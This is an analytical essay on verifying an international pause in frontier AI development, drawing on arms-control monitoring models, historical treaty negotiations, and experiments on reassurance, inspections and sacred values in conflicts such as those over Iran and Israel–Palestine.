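The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period, and G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. States weight the next period by δ. The left side is what the host can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor can offer up to all of it as a reward.

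Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, G = 5 and S = 1. The temptation is then 0.25, and the host complies if τ is at least about 20 percent. If the monitor's satellites and spies already bring τ to that level, the two states can make a deal without inspectors; otherwise, the host has to admit them.

Security concerns limit how much access a host will give a monitor. Once the monitor has learned enough about the host's weaknesses, it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit those weaknesses, than to keep the deal. The host foresees this and refuses that much access.

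A deal is possible only if the host can safely accept enough transparency to assure compliance. If compliance requires at least a 20 percent chance of detection and the host can safely accept up to 35 percent, any level in that range will work, but if the host can safely accept only 15 percent, no level will work, even though both states would gain from a deal. This is another commitment problem, because the monitor cannot bind itself to ignore useful intelligence. When a host refuses for this reason, the monitor needs to offer more reassurance.

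If openness has no effect on how a war or arms race would go, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman explain that a monitor with perfect information would see any attempt to arm at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it risks nothing by agreeing. Neither state has to trust the other, and in practice monitoring can be imperfect because the monitored state also values the deal.

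This is a strong result, but it assumes that both states save money by not arming. If a government values an AI race more than a pause, S disappears and even full transparency cannot produce a deal.

How severe the trade-off is depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on making fissile material requires inspections at a few large plants, where the work is slow and hard to disguise. A ban on turning existing material into bombs might require inspections at many military bases, where the work is quick and resembles tests of ordinary explosives. By the same reasoning, a limit on new data centres should require less access than a ban on one kind of training run, which may look much like permitted computing and take place in the same building as military work.

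How much an inspection reveals also depends on the host country. Inspections reveal little that is new in a country whose press already reports on its economy and army and whose private firms own the relevant sites, but they may reveal a great deal where the government keeps such matters secret and the sites also serve internal security. American negotiators in the Cold War believed that the openness of their society put them at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn so much without inspections.

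A third party could in theory remove the trade-off by carrying out the inspections and reporting only whether the host complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and each would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that advances in technology help if they let states see more from outside, or let a host confirm that a device collects only what the two sides agreed. They hurt if they make violations easier to hide, because monitoring must then be more intrusive.

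### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. The first concerns Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it still obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it, but it also guarded Saddam.

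The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Their suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had concealed much of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

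The second case covers the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any that another country started. Civilian aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused them for fear that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" might make France doubt its promise to defend France against Germany. This fear differs from the one in the model because Britain worried about losing a friendly state's confidence as well as giving information to an enemy.

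Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. In 1964, Washington and Moscow discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers, but the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By the SALT I agreement in 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The negotiators dropped inspections and set limits on launchers, which satellites could see, rather than on missiles.

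Talks on intermediate-range missiles took a different course, because satellites could easily miss these small, mobile missiles. Between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own facilities. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would reveal little about permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were opposing inspections mainly to hide incompetence. In 1987, the two sides signed a treaty with intrusive but limited inspections.

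These cases are good evidence that the trade-off can block a deal, but they do not establish how often it does. The three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is what states spent in the arms races Coe and Vaynman examined, not what they would have saved without the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, so the cases are not a random sample.

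Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Between the two rounds of missile talks, both the superpowers' view of the trade-off and their relations improved, and most of the experts Podvig and Woolf describe think relations improved first. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet records are hard to obtain, so much of the evidence about Moscow comes from public statements, memoirs and American assessments.

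Some of the refusals also have other explanations. According to the appendix, the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow a reason to reject it regardless of what inspectors might have seen. Demands for monitoring, like objections to it, can be insincere. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

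### Gan's model of a monitored pause

Coe and Vaynman treat the financial cost of monitoring as negligible and focus on the risk it poses to security. Gan leaves out that risk and asks how much two states would pay for monitoring during a pause in frontier AI development. The game is initially a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state receives 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a breakout that its rival does not answer, 1.0 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances.

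The leading state proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower either accepts or refuses, which leads to a race. If the follower accepts, each state pays ηm, where η is the cost per unit of monitoring, and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If one of them advances, monitors make m findings a month on average. The chance of a finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After such a finding, the other state restarts its programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0.

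A state that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if monitors catch it in time, compared with 2.5 if it complies. It has no reason to cheat if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The fraction compares what the cheat gains over a race by succeeding (3.2 − 1.0) with what it gains over a race by complying (2.5 − 1.0). Monitoring must also cost each state no more than it gains from the agreement:

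m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, so the states will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. That rate lowers each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than a race.

At this level, monitors have only about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough because a failed breakout yields a payoff of only 1.0 and a successful one yields 3.2, so cheating has an expected payoff of about 2.5, the same as compliance. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would have about a two-in-three chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require 0.192 findings a month. By Gan's formulas, this would lower each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Defence officials who insist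 on near-certain detection could therefore prevent an agreement that weaker monitoring would have sustained.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which doubles each state's capacity for research every year. While both sides comply, neither's models improve and the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it needs less time to overtake a leader that is still complying. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

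Deterrence requires m to be at least ξ/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. The required level rises from 0.0319 findings a month at the start to 0.0445 after one year and 0.0667 after two, which exceeds the maximum of 0.0556 that the states will accept. The requirement reaches that maximum when the window is 6.89 months long, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. The table gives the last month in which cooperation can hold under different assumptions.

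| Assumption | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is six months behind | Never starts |
| Equal compute and capability, 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
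| Equal compute and capability, six-month lead decisive | Never starts |

The model stops applying at 31.8, because the pause will then end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would need a window of 13.8 months, longer than the 12 they have on the first day.

Gan's equations imply that the window would stop shrinking if each side froze its stock of chips as well as its models. States would have to verify the freeze and give up the commercial value of the extra chips. They could instead plan for a shorter pause or for stricter monitoring in later years.

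Both states have a stronger reason to cooperate if they do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause carries about a third less risk if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. With this reduction applied to the payoffs, mutual restraint carries a risk of 6.8 percent instead of 10 and has a value of 2.6 instead of 2.5. Breaking out becomes less tempting and both states will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Monitors would also have to check the safety research, but the extension still works if this adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

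Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating. In the baseline case, the follower depends mostly on copying the leader, but a follower with as much compute as the leader can rely on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months even if it starts six months behind, so deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to start in this case. If the two states start level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead, and an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive.

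Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart. In the baseline, a state that discovers a breakout restarts because it gets a payoff of 1.0 by doing so and 0.6 by waiting. If the other figures stay the same, however, waiting becomes better once the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race exceeds about 53 percent.

Gan tests a more dangerous case using the simulation's risks, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4. Fear of AI therefore makes restraint more attractive, but it also makes states less willing to punish a cheat by joining the race.

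These dates are not forecasts, because Gan describes the values, costs and risks behind them as illustrative, and no evidence guides the figures for survival and strategic control. In the model, a follower wins once it overtakes the frozen leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that did nothing until the pause ended would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, so a breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Findings in the model are always true, so it omits the false alarms that Avenhaus studies. Even when an agreement can work, a race remains a stable outcome if each state expects the other to cheat. A more reliable lesson than the dates is that, for given costs and benefits, a pause becomes harder to police as compute grows.

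### Refusing monitoring and refusing restraint

Gan does not apply the model to states that refuse monitoring or restraint outright, but the limit on the burden each state will accept suggests how the two refusals differ. On this reading, which goes beyond the paper, a state that wants restraint but objects to inspectors acts as though η were very high. Gan's η covers only resources, but suppose a state also counts the secrets exposed by each unit of monitoring as a burden. At the start of the pause, it will accept a total η of up to 47, because 47 × 0.0319 is about 1.5, its whole gain from the agreement. Resources account for 27 of that, so the state will refuse if it puts the security burden at more than 20 per unit. A year into the pause, when deterrence requires more monitoring, it will refuse if the security burden is more than about 7.

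Several things could change this state's answer. Less intrusive monitoring would lower η, a faster response would lengthen the window, and matched safety research would make the agreement worth more. But a high η only partly explains the state's objection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, access also gives the monitor a reason to break the deal, and paying the host would not remove that reason.

A state in deadlock has a negative C − R, so it would refuse even if monitoring were free, perfect and harmless. In Gan's payoffs, the difference is

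C − R = (p₂ − p₀)(Y + χZ) + c − d

Here p₂ and p₀ are the risks of catastrophe in a race and in a pause, Y is the value of surviving, χZ is the state's share of strategic control, and c and d are the costs of racing and pausing. Suppose a government believes racing and pausing are equally risky, so the first term is zero. Suppose also that pausing costs it 1.0 in lost growth and influence while racing costs 0.8, which relaxes Gan's assumption that pausing costs less than racing. The difference is then 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and no value of m or η can make the agreement worthwhile.

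The same formula shows two changes that could end the deadlock. In Gan's example, Y + χZ is 3, so the government would begin to prefer a pause if it came to believe that a race adds about 7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or if the cost of pausing fell below 0.8. Either change would have to be somewhat larger to cover the cost of monitoring.

Negotiators can use this difference to learn why a state is refusing. They could offer to pay for the monitoring and propose a version that exposes very little. A state whose real objection is to intrusion should then become more willing to agree, or at least say what access it could accept. A deadlocked state that had been using its secrets as an excuse would need a different excuse. The test is imperfect, because a frightened state may doubt that the new method is harmless, and a state may hold out for better terms. Still, negotiators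 would learn more from it than from another round of general assurances.

### Deals without agreed monitoring

States can do without agreed monitoring if their national technical means are good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Intelligence services would be watching the rival anyway, so a deal that relies on them exposes nothing new and requires no extra spending. In Gan's example, intelligence that would produce one finding every 31 months on average could deter a breakout at the start of the pause. By month 24, deterrence would require one every 15 months. If intelligence met that rate, the deal could last two years without inspectors, as long as the state that found a violation could and would restart quickly.

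Negotiators can also choose limits that are easier to monitor from outside, as they did when they counted missile launchers instead of missiles. Large, slow and distinctive objects are the easiest to monitor, which favours limiting the construction of big data centres over limiting the research inside them. Sometimes a broader ban is easier to monitor. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, because nobody would then have had to tell a lorry from a troop carrier. The loss to civilian life would have been enormous. A ban on all large data centres would also be easier to monitor, but civilians would again lose a great deal.

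An agreement can work with weaker monitoring when countries have less to gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that secretly building a few extra nuclear weapons benefits a country less if its limit is one hundred than if its limit is zero. For the same reason, a high cap on training runs might be easier to sustain than a complete halt, provided that a run somewhat above the cap would not bring a decisive lead.

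Finally, if both states have assurance-game preferences, neither wants to race while the other holds back, so monitoring is not needed to deter cheating. Each state still has to expect the other to hold back, but costly signals and other confidence-building measures could create that expectation without inspectors. However, a rival may fear racing alone less than it appears to, and may actually prefer it to mutual restraint. It would then break out of the agreement, and without monitoring the other state may find out too late to respond.

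## Controlled experiments on conciliatory steps, inspection and sacred values

Formal models assume that people draw sensible conclusions from a gesture, an inspection or an offer of money. Experimenters can check this assumption by setting the payoffs and changing one condition at a time. In laboratory games, people respond to gestures roughly as the models predict, but with less trust. When they consider the issue sacred, their response to money can be the opposite of what the models predict.

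### Conciliatory steps in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model of reassurance on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played in random pairs. Each player was either benign or hostile and knew only that the other had a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of being benign. The payoffs followed the model, with each player able to earn up to $1 in the second round and between a fifth of that and twice that in the first.

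With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the second round only if they think the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate too. A player who initially puts that chance at one in three therefore needs a convincing first move from the other side.

When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves. Roughly half of all players were benign, so a cooperative move revealed little about whether a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative first moves, but many benign players no longer risked cooperating. Players' trust rose more after a cooperative first move when the first round was worth more relative to the second.

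The gestures still left a lot of doubt. When the initial odds were one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. This is a poor result, because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. The model predicted that two benign players would always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Yoder and Haynes had added the higher levels of trust because players in preliminary trials, which used only the lowest level, cooperated much less than predicted.

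The lowest level is probably closest to AI talks. In parallel surveys on AI, Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the rival government least. But governments know more about each other than these students did, and they can negotiate, whereas the players could communicate only through their moves. The experiment therefore tested costly gestures, not hotlines or talks. Like the model, it had no deadlock players.

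To test Osgood's GRIT strategy, psychologists have had subjects play repeatedly against an opponent whose moves the experimenter controls. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 subjects play three blocks of rounds. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block and always in the last. In the middle block, it either kept cooperating half the time or announced conciliatory moves and carried them out, while sometimes retaliating. Because the opponent treated both groups alike in the last block, the experimenter could see whether the conciliatory phase had a lasting effect. Lindskold also varied whether subjects chose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. The order matters in real negotiations too, because a side that moves second can first see whether the other has kept its word.

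Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, expanded the prisoner's dilemma into a game about arming and disarming. In two versions, subjects faced a scripted opponent that either copied their last move (tit for tat) or followed a conciliatory strategy. Both strategies were markedly effective at moving subjects towards cooperation or disarmament. This supports GRIT's general approach but does not show that its unilateral first steps work better than reciprocity alone.

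Unconditional generosity is riskier. In other prisoner's dilemma experiments, subjects cooperated most with an opponent whose generosity depended on their own behaviour. They exploited an opponent who was always generous, except in games whose payoffs already encouraged them to start by cooperating. Osgood therefore seems right to insist on proportionate retaliation. A government could perhaps do without it if it were sure that its rival had assurance-game preferences, but it would then have little need for GRIT.

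### Inspections, fines and bonuses

In the more complex versions of Pilisuk's game, players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons before making their final move, and the other side could refuse. Players used these requests and replies to communicate their intentions and sometimes to deceive. Accepting an inspection can therefore signal good faith, but a player who knows this can also accept one to mislead the other side.

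Players could also launch a surprise attack, and some did so out of fear even when it had almost no chance of success. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses inspectors because their findings could make an attack on it worthwhile. Pilisuk's result suggests that a frightened opponent may attack even when it has nothing to gain, which gives such a state another reason to worry. In that case, better evidence of compliance might not be enough, and the two sides may need to reduce their fear of each other first.

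Other experiments study what happens once inspectors have access. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) compares fines for people caught breaking a rule with bonuses for people found to be following it. Standard game theory predicts that fines reduce cheating but bonuses increase it.

In the Munich ticket checks, for example, doubling the €60 fine would reduce cheating from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, because the operator could cover the cost of its checks by catching half as many cheats. If the operator instead paid €1 to every passenger it found with a valid ticket, cheating would rise to about 4.1 percent, because each check would cost more and the operator would keep checking only if it caught more cheats.

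Fines were effective in the experiment, as the theory predicts. The argument against bonuses applies only when the inspector pays them and is free to inspect less. If two governments plan to reward compliance with an AI limit, it would help to have a third party pay the bonuses or to fix the number of inspections in advance by treaty.

### Public support for treaties and oversight

A government that wants an AI treaty may still need the public or a legislature to accept it. A survey experiment could measure how verification affects public support by describing the same treaty to two randomly assigned groups and mentioning inspections to only one.

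A survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was down from 81 percent in 2024 and was almost equal among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent). Respondents also considered arguments for and against, and those in favour did better, including the argument that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. The survey presented the treaty and the agency as one proposal, so the result does not show how many people would have supported a ban without enforcement.

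Americans also very strongly favour monitoring of the most powerful AI systems, according to a representative survey of 2,000 adults that Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. But someone who wants a domestic regulator to monitor AI companies may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or to an agreement that relies on American inspectors having access to Chinese data centres.

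GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded from an early survey experiment that warnings about a US–China arms race need to explain the policy trade-offs. People can favour both safety and national leadership in the abstract, so their answers show what they think of a treaty only when they are asked to choose between the two.

### How a sacred value differs from a high price

Some people refuse to give up certain things for any benefit. In 1997, the psychologists Baron and Spranca published a simple measure of such refusals. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) used it to ask 75 Iranians how they felt about Iran giving up its nuclear programme. Respondents could say that this definitely needed to happen (23 percent), that they did not object (15 percent), that it was acceptable only if the benefits were great enough (52 percent), or that it should not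 happen however great the benefits (11 percent). Researchers treat only the last answer as a sign of a sacred value, because people who give the third would still accept a trade, even though the benefits they require may be very large.

Suppose one government values its programme at $100 billion. It would refuse $40 billion to give the programme up but accept $101 billion. A second government has what economists call a lexicographic preference. It ranks every outcome in which the programme survives above every outcome in which it doesn't, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with "a" before every word beginning with "b". It considers money only when comparing outcomes that are equal in this respect, so no sum would persuade it to give the programme up.

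Yet both governments would rather give up the programme for $40 billion than for nothing, so neither a high price nor a lexicographic preference can explain a backfire effect, in which adding money makes the deal less acceptable. That effect can occur only if the payment itself does some harm. For example, if being seen to sell the programme feels as bad as losing $60 billion, a payment of $40 billion makes the deal worse by $20 billion.

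"Taboo trade-off" is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for exchanging a sacred value for a secular one, such as money. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, people respond to proposals for such trades with anger and disgust, become less flexible in negotiation and pay little attention to costs and benefits.

An experiment that compares one sum with no money cannot show whether these respondents would refuse every offer. If the harm in the example stayed at $60 billion, a payment of $200 billion would still make the deal more attractive, but if the insult grew with the payment, a larger offer would make the deal less attractive. A respondent who answers "however great the benefits" may also never have imagined benefits as large as preventing a war.

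Some psychologists have called such values "pseudosacred" for this reason. In their experiments, which mostly used North American students and unrealistic scenarios, people abandoned supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily. These subjects had little at stake, so the next step was to present realistic deals to people in an actual conflict.

### Experiments with Israelis and Palestinians

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises on offer. Those who opposed them whatever the benefit, whom the researchers called "moral absolutists", made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and a large majority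 of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful concession from the participant's own side. The second added a material benefit to the basic version, and the third instead added a concession by the adversary on one of its sacred values. All three deals led to a Jewish state and a Palestinian state.

| Participants | Basic deal | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
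|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the legitimacy of the right of return but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
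| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the legitimacy of the right of return |
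| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

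Adding the material benefits made participants who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as a bargaining model would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Absolutists reacted this way even when the benefit was peace and prosperity instead of money, so distaste for cash does not fully explain their reaction.

The symbolic additions had the opposite effect. An Israeli concession almost halved the odds that a Palestinian student would react with intense anger and disgust. If a third of students would otherwise have reacted that way, the share would fall to about a fifth. A Palestinian concession reduced the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. An Israeli concession almost halved the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The results for support for violence were less consistent than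 those for anger, as Ginges and colleagues report a fall among settlers and refugees but not among students.

The researchers designed the symbolic additions to leave the practical terms unchanged. For example, the first deal offered to settlers already excluded the return of refugees, so a Palestinian promise to give up the claim gave Israel nothing more in practice. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed. Kydd's costly signals, by contrast, work by persuading the receiver that the sender will comply. A symbolic concession can make a deal less offensive to people who still doubt that the other side will keep it, but those people would also need verification.

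These findings are stronger than those from laboratory experiments on students because the participants lived with the conflict, and the pattern appeared in several groups on both sides. But the deals were still hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by expressing outrage. The symbolic versions reduced anger and made extreme opposition less common, but that doesn't mean most absolutists would have voted for them.

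*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports more hopeful results from a different kind of survey, which measured how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians value the components of a peace agreement. Of 256 possible deals, both groups preferred 55 to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Both sides generally preferred deals with these elements to deals that created an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

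This finding shows that a bargaining range can exist in a conflict full of sacred claims, and that tangible benefits can be part of the deal. It is compatible with the backfire effect, since a population as a whole can prefer a deal that enrages some of its members. The first experiment therefore does not justify a rule against ever offering material benefits. Both studies support the value of recognition.

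### Experiments on Iran's nuclear programme

Jerusalem and the right of return have deep religious and historical roots. Iran's nuclear programme is much newer, which makes it a better guide to whether people could come to see a technology such as AI as sacred. Iranian leaders called the nuclear programme an inalienable right and linked the dispute over it to Iran's struggle to nationalise its oil in the twentieth century.

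In the 2009 survey, half of the 75 participants read a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically reduce military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal with an added $40 billion payment from the European Union. Only eight participants held the programme sacred. Among them, those who read the version with money predicted that Iranians would be angrier about the deal and approve of it less than those who read the version without it. Dehghani and colleagues defended the result by pointing out that only a large effect can reach statistical significance in so small a sample. But for the same reason, a small study that finds a significant effect is likely to overestimate its size.

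Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) followed this up in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, an experiment with 1,418 Iranians, 56 percent of them living in Iran. All participants read about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. One randomly assigned group read only this. A second also read that the United Nations would give Iran $40 billion, and a third that the United Nations would impose further sanctions if Iran refused.

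Fourteen percent of participants, or 193 people, held nuclear energy sacred, and they approved of all the deals less than the others did. Their reactions to the money and to the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined those who read about the money or the threat and compared them with those who read the basic deal. Adding either money or a threat lowered these participants' approval (p = 0.04) and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians (p = 0.01).

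The result for approval is fragile, and weaker than the result for anger. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the additions had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value of 0.04 for approval comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A one-tailed test is defensible here because earlier studies had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.08.

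Combining the groups also leaves it unclear how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the sanctions. The 193 holders of a sacred value were spread over three deals, so about 64 would have read each one. The study is presented as the first to demonstrate that a threat can backfire, but the pooled comparison is better evidence that money and threats together backfire than that threats alone do.

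The researchers checked whether suspicion could explain the results, since a generous offer might make people wonder what is wrong with the deal. They asked participants how misleading they found it, and controlling for their answers did not change the results.

Neither the $40 billion offer nor the threat significantly changed the approval or expected anger of the other 86 percent, who had no sacred value to protect. By contrast, material benefits had softened the Israelis and Palestinians who were not absolutists. The 86 percent may have doubted that any of the money would reach them, or may have paid little attention to the financial terms of an imaginary deal.

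A second experiment offered 579 people the same deals but replaced nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. Seventy-five of them (13%) held the weapons programme sacred, but adding money or a threat did not significantly change their approval or the anger they expected. The researchers found that Iranians associated nuclear energy more strongly than nuclear weapons with respect for their country, religious duty and national value. Many Iranian religious leaders had also declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

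This explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence that energy and weapons differ is weak. The second experiment had far fewer people with a sacred value, so it was more likely to miss a real effect. The researchers directly compared the backfire effect in the two experiments and found no significant difference for approval (p = 0.55) and a borderline one for anger (p = 0.07). The safest reading is that they found a modest backfire effect for energy and could not establish one for weapons.

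### From citizens to governments

The Iranian participants, whom the researchers recruited online, were mostly young, male and educated, so they were not a representative sample of their country. Sacred values were more common among participants inside Iran (15 percent) than abroad (10 percent), and more common in rural provinces than in areas such as Tehran. The national share may therefore have been higher than 14 percent.

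Dehghani and colleagues argue that even a small minority can be decisive, as the Alawites were when they ruled Syria. The Iranians with sacred values felt closer to the regime than other participants did, which makes it more likely that some members of the regime shared those values. But a government's supporters can be more committed to its slogans than its ministers are. A leader may use sacred language to rally the public or to get better terms, and then find it hard to accept a compromise that the public has learned to reject.

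The researchers also note that Iran enriched more uranium as sanctions increased. This is weak evidence for a backfire effect, because foreign governments imposed sanctions in response to the enrichment. Iran's government accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, so its earlier talk of an inalienable right did not rule out every bargain.

Interviews with leaders offer more direct evidence. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod spoke to leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to compare their responses with the public's. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, after which negotiations over the right of return could begin. This fits the survey findings, as Hamad asked for an apology, not money. But in 2009 Ramadan Shallah, the leader of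 Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod that he would never accept Israel's existence, according to *What Sustains Wars*. No symbolic gesture that leaves Israel in existence seems likely to satisfy someone who holds that position.

Leaders have an incentive to overstate their commitments, so what they sacrifice for a commitment is more informative than what they say about it. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, argued in 2006 that refusing to recognise Israel must be one of Hamas's core values. Hamas had endured an international boycott, unpaid government workers and the risk of assassination when a few words might have brought relief. The refusal works like a costly signal because a bluffer would have had good reason to give in. But Hamas might still have been willing to recognise Israel in exchange for a very large concession, or its leaders might have feared that recognition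 would lose them their supporters.

The alternatives to a deal also affect how firmly a party can stand on principle. A government that loses little by walking away can easily call its programme sacred, while one that faces economic collapse must decide whether it really holds the programme sacred. In an AI race, a government that expects to win also expects to lose little by refusing a deal, so foreign negotiators may find it hard to tell whether it has a sacred value or is merely confident of winning.

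Negotiators would usually test whether a value is sacred by raising the offer. Someone with a price should become more willing to agree, and someone bluffing might drop the pretence in private, but someone with a sacred value may take offence and break off talks. Starting with symbolic gestures is therefore safer. If the other side softens its position after receiving recognition or an apology, material terms can follow. If it ignores the gesture and asks for more chips or money, it was probably willing to trade the value all along.

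### Offers that can still work

An apology acknowledges a past wrong, and recognition accepts the legitimacy of the other side's claim even if that side agrees not to exercise it. Both can require little materially, but the experiments do not show that they are easy to give. In one version the Palestinian students read, the basic deal required Palestinians to recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and many of the students treated that recognition as a sacrifice. A gesture that reassures one public may be a taboo trade-off for the other, so negotiators need to test it on both.

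The two sides can also exchange one sacred value for another. Ginges and colleagues expected this to help because people want losses to be fair, even when an adversary's loss brings them no practical benefit. Each side can then tell its public that it gave up a principle in return for the other side giving up one of its own, not for money.

Scientific American reports that Tetlock and other psychologists have tested two ways of reframing an exchange. One is to use vague language about "costs and benefits" so that people do not notice a taboo trade-off. The other is to present a painful choice as the only way to protect something equally important. For example, people are more willing to accept the sale of organs when told that it is the only way to save lives.

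Hiding a payment seems a poor fit for a treaty, which journalists and opposition politicians will read closely. Once they expose the payment, the public may be angrier than if negotiators had described it honestly. Reframing the deal is more promising for AI if the danger is real. A government could present a pause as protection against a loss of control rather than a sale of the nation's technological future. It would have to persuade the public that the pause was necessary, which is much harder before a serious accident than after one.

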